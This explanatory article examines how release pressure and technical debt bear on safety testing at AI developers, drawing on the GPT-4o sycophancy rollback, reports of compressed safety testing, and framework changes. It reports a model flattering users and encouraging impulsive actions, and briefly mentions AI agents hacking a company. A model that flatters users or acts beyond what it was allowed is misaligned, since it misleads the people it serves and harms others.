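# Release pressure, technical debt and safety at commercial AI developers

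## What are release pressure, technical debt and a rollback?

Commercial AI developers are companies that train artificial intelligence models and earn money from them, often by selling access over the internet. Competitors, customers and investors all influence when these companies release their products. A rival may launch first, a customer's contract may set a delivery date, or investors may expect a product by the end of the quarter. Release pressure is anything that would leave a company worse off if it released later. It is separate from release cadence, which is how often an organisation releases. For example, a team that releases only once in two years may still face a deadline it cannot move.

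The worry is that people who are short of time take shortcuts, the shortcuts stay in the product, and the product later fails and has to be withdrawn. Engineers call shortcuts technical debt when they save time now but make later changes to a system slower or riskier. Withdrawal means taking back or suspending a product that people already use. A rollback is a form of withdrawal in which the developer replaces the released version with an earlier one.

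### The debt metaphor

The comparison with debt comes from the programmer Ward Cunningham's 1992 report on his team's work on WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios. "Shipping first time code is like going into debt," he wrote (quoted in Wiese, 2026, *A Practical Guide to Establishing Technical Debt Management*). A little debt speeds up development if the team soon rewrites the code, but it becomes dangerous if nobody does.

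A small example shows the three quantities involved. Suppose a company runs a chat service and wants to limit free accounts to 20 messages a day, starting on Friday. The quick way is to paste the rule into every program that needs it:

```python
# web_page.py
if plan == "free" and sent_today >= 20: refuse()

# phone_app.py
if plan == "free" and sent_today >= 20: refuse()

# developer_access.py
if plan == "free" and sent_today >= 20: refuse()
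```

The slower way is to write the rule once, with a table of limits, and have all three programs call it:

```python
LIMITS = {"free": 20}

def over_limit(plan, sent_today):
    return plan in LIMITS and sent_today >= LIMITS[plan]
```

Next month the company adds a student plan with a limit of 50. In the first version, a programmer has to find and edit three files, and if she forgets the phone app, students who use it have no limit. In the second, she adds one entry to the table. The time saved before Friday is the loan. The work of replacing the three copies with one rule is the principal, and the extra effort at every change until that work is done is the interest.

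Three lines take minutes to repair. *Technical Debt* (Fowler, 2019) gives a hypothetical example of a program with a muddled structure throughout. Adding a feature takes six days, instead of the four it would take with a clean structure, and cleaning up the structure takes five. Fowler gave no figure for the time saved at the start, so the table below uses assumed figures of eight days to build the first version properly and five with the shortcut.

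| Later changes | Built properly | Shortcut, never repaired | Shortcut, repaired before the first change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 days | 11 days | 14 days |
| 2 | 16 days | 17 days | 18 days |
| 3 | 20 days | 23 days | 22 days |
| 10 | 48 days | 65 days | 50 days |

If only one later change is needed, the shortcut still saves time overall. With two or more changes, the extra work takes longer than the shortcut saved, and with three or more, repairing the shortcut takes less time than leaving it in place. Even a team that repairs it at once works two days longer in total than a team that built properly, but it ships three days sooner, which can be worth the extra work. Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues (2025), in *Reframing Technical Debt*, accept that the benefit of a debt sometimes outweighs the interest, for instance when a contract fixes the release date. Fowler is more doubtful. He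 thinks that poor internal quality starts to slow a team down within weeks, so many teams that take on debt to go faster still deliver later than they would have without it. He adds that nobody can measure these effects objectively.

Unlike interest on a bank loan, which builds up over time, the extra work caused by technical debt arises only when a programmer has to change the code in question. Bad code that nobody changes adds no work, so a system that is about to be switched off can contain any amount of it. Wiese argues that technical debt has become a larger problem in recent years because many teams now change their software continually, in some cases by the minute.

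Cunningham meant something narrower by technical debt than most people do today. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he recalled that he wanted to explain to his boss why the team kept reorganising a program that already worked. He favoured rushing software out to gain experience with it, provided the programmers then put what they had learned back into the code, but he never favoured writing it badly. *Managing Technical Debt* (Allman, 2012) uses the wider sense, which is the one relevant to release pressure. It counts skipped documentation, unwritten tests and skimped security among the debts that engineers take on under pressure to meet a ship date.

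Researchers have since agreed on a more formal definition, which Avgeriou and colleagues adopt. Technical debt consists of design or implementation choices that are expedient in the short term but can make future changes more costly or impossible. It affects the system's internal qualities, chiefly how easily engineers can maintain and extend it. But the interest on the debt includes "induced defects" as well as lost speed, so a shortcut taken for convenience can become a safety problem. The programmer who misses one of three copies, for example, introduces a fault into the product because of an older shortcut.

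### Clean code and untested behaviour

Code debt is the part of technical debt that lies in the source code, where automatic tools can find some of it, such as duplicated passages. In *A systematic mapping study on technical debt and its management*, Li, Avgeriou and Liang (2015) sorted 94 studies and found ten types of debt. Code debt came up most often, in 38 of the studies, while test debt, meaning shortcuts in testing such as missing tests, came up in 24. Thirty-two of the studies offered no evidence for their claims about debt.

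Li and colleagues also found that studies disagreed about whether defects are a type of technical debt. Eleven studies treated them as debt, while four others objected on the ground that users can see defects but not debt. If defects count as debt, then "debt leads to defects" is true by definition, so testing that claim requires keeping the two separate.

AI models require a second distinction, between faults in code and faults in trained behaviour, because much of what a language model does comes from its training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A tool that scans source code can find nothing wrong with a model that flatters its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive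 actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that the cause lay in post-training, the stage after general training that shapes how a model answers. During this stage, OpenAI scores the model's answers with several reward signals and adjusts the model towards answers that score well. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

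OpenAI tested the update, and its general evaluations looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others the old, and the small group with the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, let alone a launch-blocking evaluation, which is a test that a model must pass before release. Its existing launch-blocking evaluations mostly covered direct harm by malicious users.

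Such a gap counts as test debt if the team knew it needed the test and put it off, and every later update then carries the risk. If nobody had thought of the test, the team lacked knowledge, and another month might not have helped. OpenAI's case falls somewhere between the two, and the company did not blame a shortage of time. Its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were working on related problems, but none of that work had yet become part of the release process.

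### What a developer can take back

A hosted model runs on the developer's own computers, and users only send requests to it, so the developer can replace it for everyone. OpenAI began its April rollout on a Thursday and completed it on the Friday. On Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's own words. On Monday it started a full rollback to the earlier model, which took around 24 hours. A slower staged rollout, in which a developer gives a new version to a small share of users and widens access only if nothing goes wrong, would have limited how many people encountered the fault before the rollback. The rollback could not undo anything users had already done on the newer model's advice.

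Undoing a release is harder for makers of cars and medical devices because their customers hold the product. A recall is a formal correction or removal of a regulated product, recorded by an authority. Some recalls are only software updates, so a list of recalls can include both small code changes and replacements of dangerous parts.

A developer cannot recall published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has a copy can run it or pass it on. Safety tests can therefore keep a model out of circulation only if they are done before its weights are released. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model named WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that several people had already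 downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. One of these copies, Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B*, was still available in July 2026 and had been downloaded 9,808 times in the preceding month.

### From pressure to withdrawal

The suspicion that haste makes AI less safe amounts to a causal chain:

release pressure → shortcut → debt or a missed test → a fault that reaches users → withdrawal

Each arrow is a separate claim, and each can be false while the others are true.

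To show that pressure produces shortcuts, a researcher needs to measure the pressure independently of how the product turned out, and compare the work with similar work done under less pressure. Shortcuts alone prove little, because they have other causes. Fowler distinguishes debt that a team takes on deliberately from debt it incurs without noticing, as when a team learns only after a year's work how the program should have been designed. The WizardLM team gave a similarly innocent explanation for missing a test. In a post reproduced by FavTutor, a programming website, the team said that it had not released a model for months and did not know the new release process. This explanation does not involve a deadline, though outsiders have no easy way to check it.

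The next step concerns which shortcuts survive until release. Programmers repair many shortcuts soon after taking them, so the evidence has to come from records made over time, either snapshots of the code or logs of which tests a team planned, ran and dropped. In *Racing Against the Clock*, Edbert, Codabux and Verdecchia (2025) took daily snapshots of eight open-source projects and tracked how code debt changed as 371 releases approached. This design compares each project with itself, which is wise because Avgeriou and colleagues consider comparisons of debt between projects difficult, if not impossible. The study covers only code debt, and an approaching release date is only one kind of pressure.

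The best evidence that technical debt causes faults traces a particular failure to a particular shortcut. Allman gives an example from outside AI, in which the email system of the University of California, Berkeley, went down in November 2011 after two disks failed in short succession. The university had known that the system was near capacity, and its chief information officer said afterwards that he had decided against a million-dollar upgrade because he planned to replace the system within 12 months. The system therefore failed at a known weak point after a recorded decision not to upgrade it, though the pressure came from the budget, not from a release date. Allman also recalls a project of his own in which, he says, an artificially short schedule caused a high defect rate. He may well be right, but that is one engineer's memory, and there is no second project on a longer schedule to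 compare it with. Where the suspected cause is a missed test, researchers can check more directly by running the test on the withdrawn version to see whether it would have caught the fault.

To test the last arrow, from fault to withdrawal, a researcher needs the stated reason for each withdrawal and a list of faults that didn't lead to one because the developer patched them, tolerated them or never heard of them. The list of faults is much harder to get than the stated reasons.

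Two difficulties affect the whole chain. The first is that there may be a confounder, a third factor that could explain why two things occur together. For example, an inexperienced team may fall behind schedule and also write faulty code, without the schedule having caused the faults. The second is that later steps in the chain can cause earlier ones. Wiese describes how debt makes work take longer than planned, so projects run late and the pressure to meet the next date grows. Researchers who find pressure and debt together therefore have to establish which came first.

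No single group of insiders sees the whole path from deadline to technical debt to failure. According to Wiese, developers know about the shortcuts and feel the deadline, but often can't say where it came from. Business managers set the dates and later see the failures, but not the debt in between. Testimony from inside an AI company probably has the same gaps. An engineer can report that a test was too short, and an executive can explain why the deadline wasn't moved, but it usually takes both accounts to connect the short test to the deadline.

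### Counting withdrawals

It is tempting to skip the chain and simply count how often each developer has had to take something back. The count is the product of four numbers, and only one of them is about how safe the releases were:

withdrawals = releases × share with a serious fault × share of those faults noticed × share of noticed faults that lead to a withdrawal

A company can withdraw fewer releases than another even though it ships more bad ones. Suppose two companies each release 20 versions in a year. The first ships two bad versions, notices both and withdraws both. The second ships eight bad versions, notices four and withdraws one, leaving seven in use.

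The number of users also affects the result, through the third term. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives ChatGPT's weekly users as 500 million at the time of the rollback. If a fault appears once in ten million conversations, and each user has one conversation a week, it would appear about 50 times a week in a service of that size. In a service with 50,000 users, it would appear once in roughly four years. The developer with more users will therefore look worse on rare faults even if the two models are identical.

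The fourth term depends on the developer's honesty, and so does whether anyone outside hears of the withdrawal at all. OpenAI had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. A company can change a hosted model and change it back without telling anyone, and no authority keeps a register of such changes, as authorities do for recalls. Withdrawal also depends on how easy and effective it is. A developer who can reverse a release in a day will do so for smaller faults than a manufacturer who has to write to every owner, and a developer who has published weights may see no point in withdrawing them.

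A developer may withdraw a model without knowing of a fault in it. Microsoft's researchers took WizardLM 2 down because they had not run a test, though no one had shown that the model would fail it. A count of withdrawals would not distinguish this from the GPT-4o rollback, which came after the behaviour had reached the public. It would be fairer to compare developers by running the same outside tests on all their releases, including those that were never withdrawn.

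## How much pressure to release are AI developers under?

Companies seldom publish estimates of what delaying a release would cost them, so outsiders have to infer the pressure from the market and from the companies' finances. Outsiders rely mostly on willing employees to tell them whether that pressure reaches the people who build and test the models.

### Competition for first place

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ranks language models on a composite performance measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, cites Epoch's count that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024 and that the lead had changed another 17 times by the summer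 of 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

If a developer spends two more months testing a model that would rank first today, a better model may well come out in the meantime, and the developer will launch in second place. The commercial loss depends on whether customers switch for a small difference in quality, which the index does not measure. Epoch argues in *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* that a company that stopped improving its models would struggle to keep an advantage, because the best open models that run on a personal computer trail the frontier by a year or less. This is an inference from performance data and does not establish how managers choose release dates.

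### Revenue, costs and investors

Anthropic and OpenAI also spent 2026 raising money.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | about $10 billion |
| Growth on the second quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | profit, 11% of revenue | loss of $10.9 billion |
| Latest fundraising | $81.3 billion on the stock market, $26 billion privately | $15 billion |
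| Valuation | about $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion |

The Anthropic figures come from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026), except for the profit margin, which comes from Bloomberg by way of blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The OpenAI figures come from Interfax-Ukraine (2026), which cited CNBC and its sources. They are less certain because OpenAI is not yet publicly traded and does not have to publish accounts.

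At these growth rates, a month's delay matters commercially. Anthropic's annualised revenue, meaning recent sales scaled up to a full year, reached $81 billion at the end of October, $10 billion more than a month earlier, which is equivalent to roughly $800 million of extra sales per month. Releasing a model four weeks late to allow more testing would not forfeit all of those extra sales, but it might forfeit some, and a manager who asks for the delay has to justify that loss.

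Some of the pressure comes from bills the companies have already agreed to pay. The Wall Street Journal, quoted by Mowshowitz, put Anthropic's cloud computing agreements at around $450 billion over the next seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. Its customers, however, pay largely according to use. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus (the document it had to file before selling shares to the public) that slower growth than expected could therefore leave it short of cash.

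Anthropic may not be short of money now. Primack (2026) wrote in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that AI giants need more investment because their revenue isn't keeping pace with their spending. But Mowshowitz considers Anthropic profitable and points out that it held over $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. A company with that much money can afford to ship a model some weeks late, even if it would prefer not to.

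OpenAI has less room to delay a release. Its third-quarter operating loss exceeded its revenue. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI sought $30 billion in September at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, then lowered both targets after investors showed less interest than it had expected. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), two sources told Reuters that OpenAI had hurried to secure commitments before Anthropic's listing. One of them said OpenAI had told investors that growth accelerated after it launched its GPT-6 Astra model. If so, a launch helps OpenAI raise money as well as win customers, and a delay could hurt both efforts.

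A company that lists on the stock market must also describe its own weak points. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it might develop new models too quickly to leave time to evaluate and safeguard them, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported. Companies routinely list everything that could conceivably go wrong, so Anthropic was admitting only that testing time could run short. It tied this danger to AI models' growing part in its own research rather than to a deadline, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic is asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

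Testimony from inside Anthropic is more limited. The State of AI reports that Coxon, a researcher who joined in 2026 because of the company's reputation for safety and has since left, told the Wall Street Journal that its safety work is sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving. He gave his name, which makes his account more credible, but the remark is general and does not identify a test that anyone cut short.

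### Seven weeks to build Codex

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who liked working at OpenAI, gives the most detailed account of working conditions there in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). It covers the year or so he spent at the company from May 2024, and in particular the launch of Codex, an agent that writes and edits code for a user. In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent during 2025. By February, he wrote, the staff were "feeling the pressure to launch", with rival coding tools multiplying.

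About 17 people then built the product in seven weeks, from the first lines of code to the public release. French-Owen worked until 11 or midnight most nights and through most weekends, "because every week counted". When the team needed help to meet its launch date, two more engineers from ChatGPT joined the next day. On the last night, five people stayed up until 4 a.m. to deploy the main program, then returned for an announcement at 8 a.m.

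In a separate part of the essay, he also described code debt. Teams at OpenAI often wrote their own version of something that already existed, and he saw around half a dozen libraries for jobs such as managing queues. This is the same kind of duplication as the 20-message limit pasted into three files, but across a large company. The main backend program had become "a bit of a dumping ground", and the automatic checks on the shared code failed "a lot more frequently than you might expect".

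French-Owen attributed the duplication to a habit of letting whichever team does the work make the decisions, and the other problems to an engineering staff that had grown quickly without enough tools. He did not say that the conditions in the first description caused these problems. OpenAI went from a little over 1,000 employees to over 3,000 in his first year. Growth on that scale is a confounder, because it could produce messy code even without deadlines. French-Owen added that teams differed widely in pace, and that colleagues were putting a lot of effort into fixing the code.

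His essay is good evidence of release pressure on one team, since he signed it and was describing his own work. It is also good evidence that OpenAI had code debt, but it leaves open whether the pressure caused the debt. The sprint did not secure the market for OpenAI. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said in late 2026 that it had struggled to gain traction with coding agents in the first half of that year, when Codex received little attention compared with Anthropic's Claude Code (Ryan, *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness*).

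French-Owen thought outsiders underestimated OpenAI's safety work. He saw a large number of people building safety systems, mostly against practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons, and fewer working on theoretical risks such as AI systems that seek power. Most of this work went unpublished, which he considered a mistake. He was not on a safety team, though, so he was less well placed to judge whether those teams had enough time before a launch.

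### One week to test GPT-4o

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported on the tests that preceded the first release of GPT-4o that May, almost a year before the sycophantic update (the Sun Journal reprinted the article). The tests were part of OpenAI's new preparedness protocol, which tested whether a model could contribute to catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Three people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressed to rush the tests to meet it. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three said. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited employees to a launch party.

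All three were anonymous, which would normally make the story hard to weigh, but a representative of the preparedness team who defended the company, also unnamed, confirmed to the Post that the tests took place within a single week. He said this was enough time to complete them, though he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had afterwards resolved not to do it that way again. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and would allow more time in future.

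The representative also described precautions. He had seen in April that time would be tight, and had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed and booked human evaluators in several cities so that testing could start as soon as the model arrived. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews the results and advises the leadership, that it would have little time to analyse them.

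So both sides agree that the tests had to fit the release date. This is about as well established as anything in this field, and it supports the first step in the causal chain, from pressure to a shortcut. It doesn't support the later steps, because even the employees who complained expected the model to pass, and the Post did not report a dangerous capability that a longer test would have caught.

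The motive is less clear than the timing. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* suggested that the managers might have accepted the risk for commercial success, or might have thought the safety concerns were exaggerated. A manager who regards a test as a formality will shorten it even under mild pressure.

Two former employees made broader complaints under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Saunders had left in February 2024, before the GPT-4o tests, so if he was right, that week in May was not an isolated case.

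### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing time again. The article cited eight people, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 was tested for six months, whereas testers of the forthcoming o3 model had days, according to a summary of the report in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. The sources said OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. "It's reckless," said one current tester, quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

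OpenAI replied that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. He has a point about the comparison with six months, because the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing took place. A program can run in an afternoon what once took a group of people several weeks.

The report also contained two complaints that had less to do with speed. OpenAI had committed to tests in which specialists train a model further on purpose-made data to learn how much a determined misuser could get out of it. The Financial Times said that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. Automation would not resolve this complaint, which is that newer models did not get the test. OpenAI said that there was no standard requirement for such tests and that it documented its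 practice openly. The other complaint was that testers worked on checkpoints, intermediate versions of a model that the developer goes on changing. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI said that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

This evidence is weaker than the Post's, despite coming from eight sources rather than three, because OpenAI confirmed only that it had changed its method, and it presented the change as an improvement. The company's test logs for each model would settle much of the dispute.

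French-Owen, the Post's sources and the Financial Times' sources all describe OpenAI. They mention Google, Meta and xAI as rivals that OpenAI was watching, and the coverage also mentions the Chinese developer DeepSeek as one. Their accounts don't show whether those companies test their models more or less hurriedly than OpenAI does.

### Safety rules that depend on competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic both take competition into account in the rules meant to restrain them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers capabilities that could cause severe harm. In April 2025 the company added a clause under which it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

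OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* set conditions for any adjustment. The company would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly announce the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

The case for such a clause rests on marginal risk, meaning the harm that a release adds to what would happen anyway. If anyone can already get dangerous help from an unprotected system, strict safeguards on a second system prevent less harm but are no less of a burden on its developer. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and cited Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks. One possible objection is that if every careful developer adopts the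 same clause, a single careless one can lower the requirements for all the others, because each need only remain somewhat better than the worst. OpenAI's conditions limit how far this could go, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them. After its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework (Business Today, *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*), so the 2025 wording may no longer hold.

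Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the first version, from September 2023, promised to pause development if the company's models advanced beyond its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company instead publishes nonbinding safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review.

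Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar safety measures, which would leave risks that its own approach could not fully mitigate. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will accept outside evaluators even if other developers do not, but will slow development only if the whole industry does. On this view, Anthropic would lose its position by pausing alone, without reducing the danger.

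Critics think Anthropic gave up its promise to pause as keeping it came to cost more money. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, notes that each loosening of the company's policy came at a higher valuation, and that version 3.0 appeared in the month Anthropic raised $30 billion. This is weak evidence, because the valuation was rising throughout and any change would have come at a higher one. The essay has better evidence from SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management. SaferAI cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, when the company replaced numerical thresholds with looser descriptions, and to 1.7 a year later. Both cuts came before Anthropic dropped the pause promise.

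If a model typically leads for about seven weeks, as Epoch's count suggests, a developer will seldom have a lead it could call significant, so the new condition for requiring a pause will seldom be met. Anthropic need not measure its lead by Epoch's index, and a lead in unreleased models could be longer. But a rule that applies only to a company with a significant lead gives little protection in a close race, when release pressure is greatest.

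### Testing time in 2026

In 2026 developers also began to face some pressure to delay releases. In June President Trump signed an executive order that lets developers voluntarily give the US government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before trusted partners receive them. On 26 June OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reported, and at first limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing "is not a bad idea" but objected to the government choosing the customers. OpenAI also cautioned that this degree of oversight should not become permanent.

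The thirty-day limit applies to government access, so it does not show how long OpenAI's own testers get. A common waiting period could still reduce release pressure. If all the leading American developers take part, a month's wait puts each of them at less of a disadvantage, because their rivals are waiting too. The arrangement would not cover developers in other countries.

By November, after the pauses of that summer and autumn, OpenAI was describing delay as its policy. It wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety requirements "slow the pace of model releases", and that it had held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its standards. This is the company's own account, published while it was still looking for investors. But outsiders can check a decision to hold back a finished model more easily than a claim about thoroughness, and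 this one shows that OpenAI's release dates can move.

On 16 November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside the company for four months. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That restriction matters for judging haste because the GPT-4o story came from employees. Apollo's four months aren't comparable with the week in May 2024, because Apollo is studying how OpenAI trains, tests and uses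 several models internally, while the preparedness team had to clear one model for a launch date that the company's leaders had already chosen.

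## Does working to a deadline make software worse?

The employees who complained that OpenAI had rushed the GPT-4o tests could not know what longer tests would have found. Researchers who study ordinary software can examine how having less time affects the work, either by giving some people less time than others or by comparing projects with tighter and looser schedules. They use the term "time pressure" to mean that a task has less time than it seems to need. Release pressure is one cause, but poor estimates of how long the work will take are probably a more common one.

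### Faster work, lower quality

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviews 102 sources, selected from 5,414. The sources came from two databases, the references in 11 key papers, and later work that cited those papers. The review included papers that were mainly about time pressure in software work or offered evidence on it.

Kuutila and colleagues reviewed 102 papers, of which only 13 measured the results of the work and tested them statistically. Seven papers found that pressure improved efficiency, meaning how much people get done per hour or how quickly a project finishes. Two found that some pressure helped and too much hurt, and two found that efficiency fell. On quality, Kuutila and colleagues counted nine papers that found a decline, three that found an improvement and two with no data.

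The three papers that found an improvement are also among the nine that found a decline, because each used several measures or kinds of pressure and got mixed results. In two of the three, the improvement was so slight that chance easily explains it. Some of the evidence for a decline is weak too. Two of the nine papers reported no statistically significant decline, and a third judged quality partly by where people looked on a screen. There is more evidence for a loss of quality than against it, but it comes from fewer than nine solid studies. Kuutila and colleagues also warn that studies finding no effect may be less likely to be published.

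The studies measured different kinds of pressure. Some researchers asked project leaders to rate deadline pressure from one to four. Others compared the time a project was expected to take with the time the customer had agreed to. Cataldo, another researcher in the review, measured how unevenly a project's work was spread across months. His statistical model predicted 47% more defects for the most uneven workloads in the range than for the most even, but poor organisation might have caused both the uneven workloads and the defects.

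In a case study that Kuutila and colleagues describe, Lavallée and Robillard watched teams at a telecoms company deal with a shared technical problem. The company needed one proper solution, but each team was protecting its own budget, and at least 12 of them applied the same cheap patch instead. This resembles the duplicated code that French-Owen found at OpenAI, except that here the researchers saw the pressure produce the shortcut, although the pressure came from budgets rather than a release date.

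### Hiding a shortcut or admitting a delay

Robert Austin, then a professor at Harvard Business School, studied shortcuts that developers knowingly take and conceal. INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) recounts one of his cases. A team installing software in a new factory was running late. It chose a shortcut that it knew would eventually crash the system, but not until the team's part in the failure had become less obvious. The team met its deadline, but the software failed a few months later, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

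Austin modelled this choice mathematically in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* (2001). He concluded that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting more aggressive deadlines. *Impact of time pressure on software quality* (Basten, Müller and colleagues, 2021) describes and tests the model, in which two developers work for the same manager and compete for her approval.

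1. Each developer receives a task with a deadline. With probability p, the deadline is unrealistic. Neither developer knows whether the other's deadline is realistic.
2. A developer with a realistic deadline does good work on time and has nothing to decide.
3. A developer with an unrealistic deadline either reports a delay and does the work properly, or takes a shortcut and appears to be on time. The manager cannot detect the shortcut.
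4. A developer who reports a delay while the other appears to be on time suffers a career penalty, C. If both report delays, neither looks worse than the other, and neither pays the penalty.
5. Shortcuts harm the company's reputation and therefore both developers. Each loses Q₁ if one of them takes a shortcut and Q₂ if both do. C is larger than Q₂, and Q₂ is larger than Q₁.

Basten and colleagues used the values C = 4, Q₁ = 2 and Q₂ = 3. Suppose Ann has an unrealistic deadline and her colleague Ben always reports his delays. If Ann takes a shortcut, she loses 2. If she reports the delay, she loses 4 when Ben is on time and nothing when he is also late. Ben is on time with probability 1 − p, so her expected loss from reporting is 4 × (1 − p).

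When only a fifth of deadlines are unrealistic, Ann loses 3.2 on average by reporting, compared with 2 by taking the shortcut. When nine in ten are unrealistic, she loses only 0.4 on average by reporting, because Ben is nearly always late too. The two options are equally bad for her when 4 × (1 − p) = 2, where p is the share of deadlines that are unrealistic, which gives p = 0.5. *A prisoner's dilemma when agreeing to a management schedule* (2019), a blog post about the model, gives the general formula for this threshold as 1 − Q₁/C.

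The calculation changes if Ben takes a shortcut whenever his deadline is unrealistic. He then always appears to be on time, so Ann suffers the full career penalty whenever she reports a delay. His shortcuts also harm her.

| Chance that a deadline is unrealistic | Ben is honest: Ann reports | Ben is honest: Ann takes a shortcut | Ben takes shortcuts: Ann reports | Ben takes shortcuts: Ann does too |
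|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 40% | 2.4 | 2.0 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 2.9 |

The figures are Ann's expected losses when her own deadline is unrealistic. Below the threshold, Ann and Ben each do better by taking the shortcut, whatever the other does. Every unrealistic deadline therefore leads to a shortcut, and tighter deadlines lead to more shortcuts. Above the threshold, each does best by matching the other's choice. Austin's prediction requires both to settle on honesty, which is the better outcome for each of them. If they do, 100 tasks produce 40 shortcuts when 40% of deadlines are unrealistic and none when 60% are.

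Aggressive deadlines help in this model by making lateness normal, not by making people work harder. A deadline that most people miss without consequence creates little release pressure, so the model does not show that a strict launch date improves quality. According to INFORMS, Austin advised managers to keep two sets of dates, adding time to their estimates for planning and subtracting time to set developers' deadlines, which then work as stretch goals. A company can do this with internal targets, but hardly with a release date it has promised to customers.

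The alternative of giving everyone enough time also works in the model, because a developer with a realistic deadline takes no shortcuts. But Austin objects that adding slack does not always preserve quality. Basten and colleagues add that developers who know they have slack may slow down or use the extra time to build features nobody asked for.

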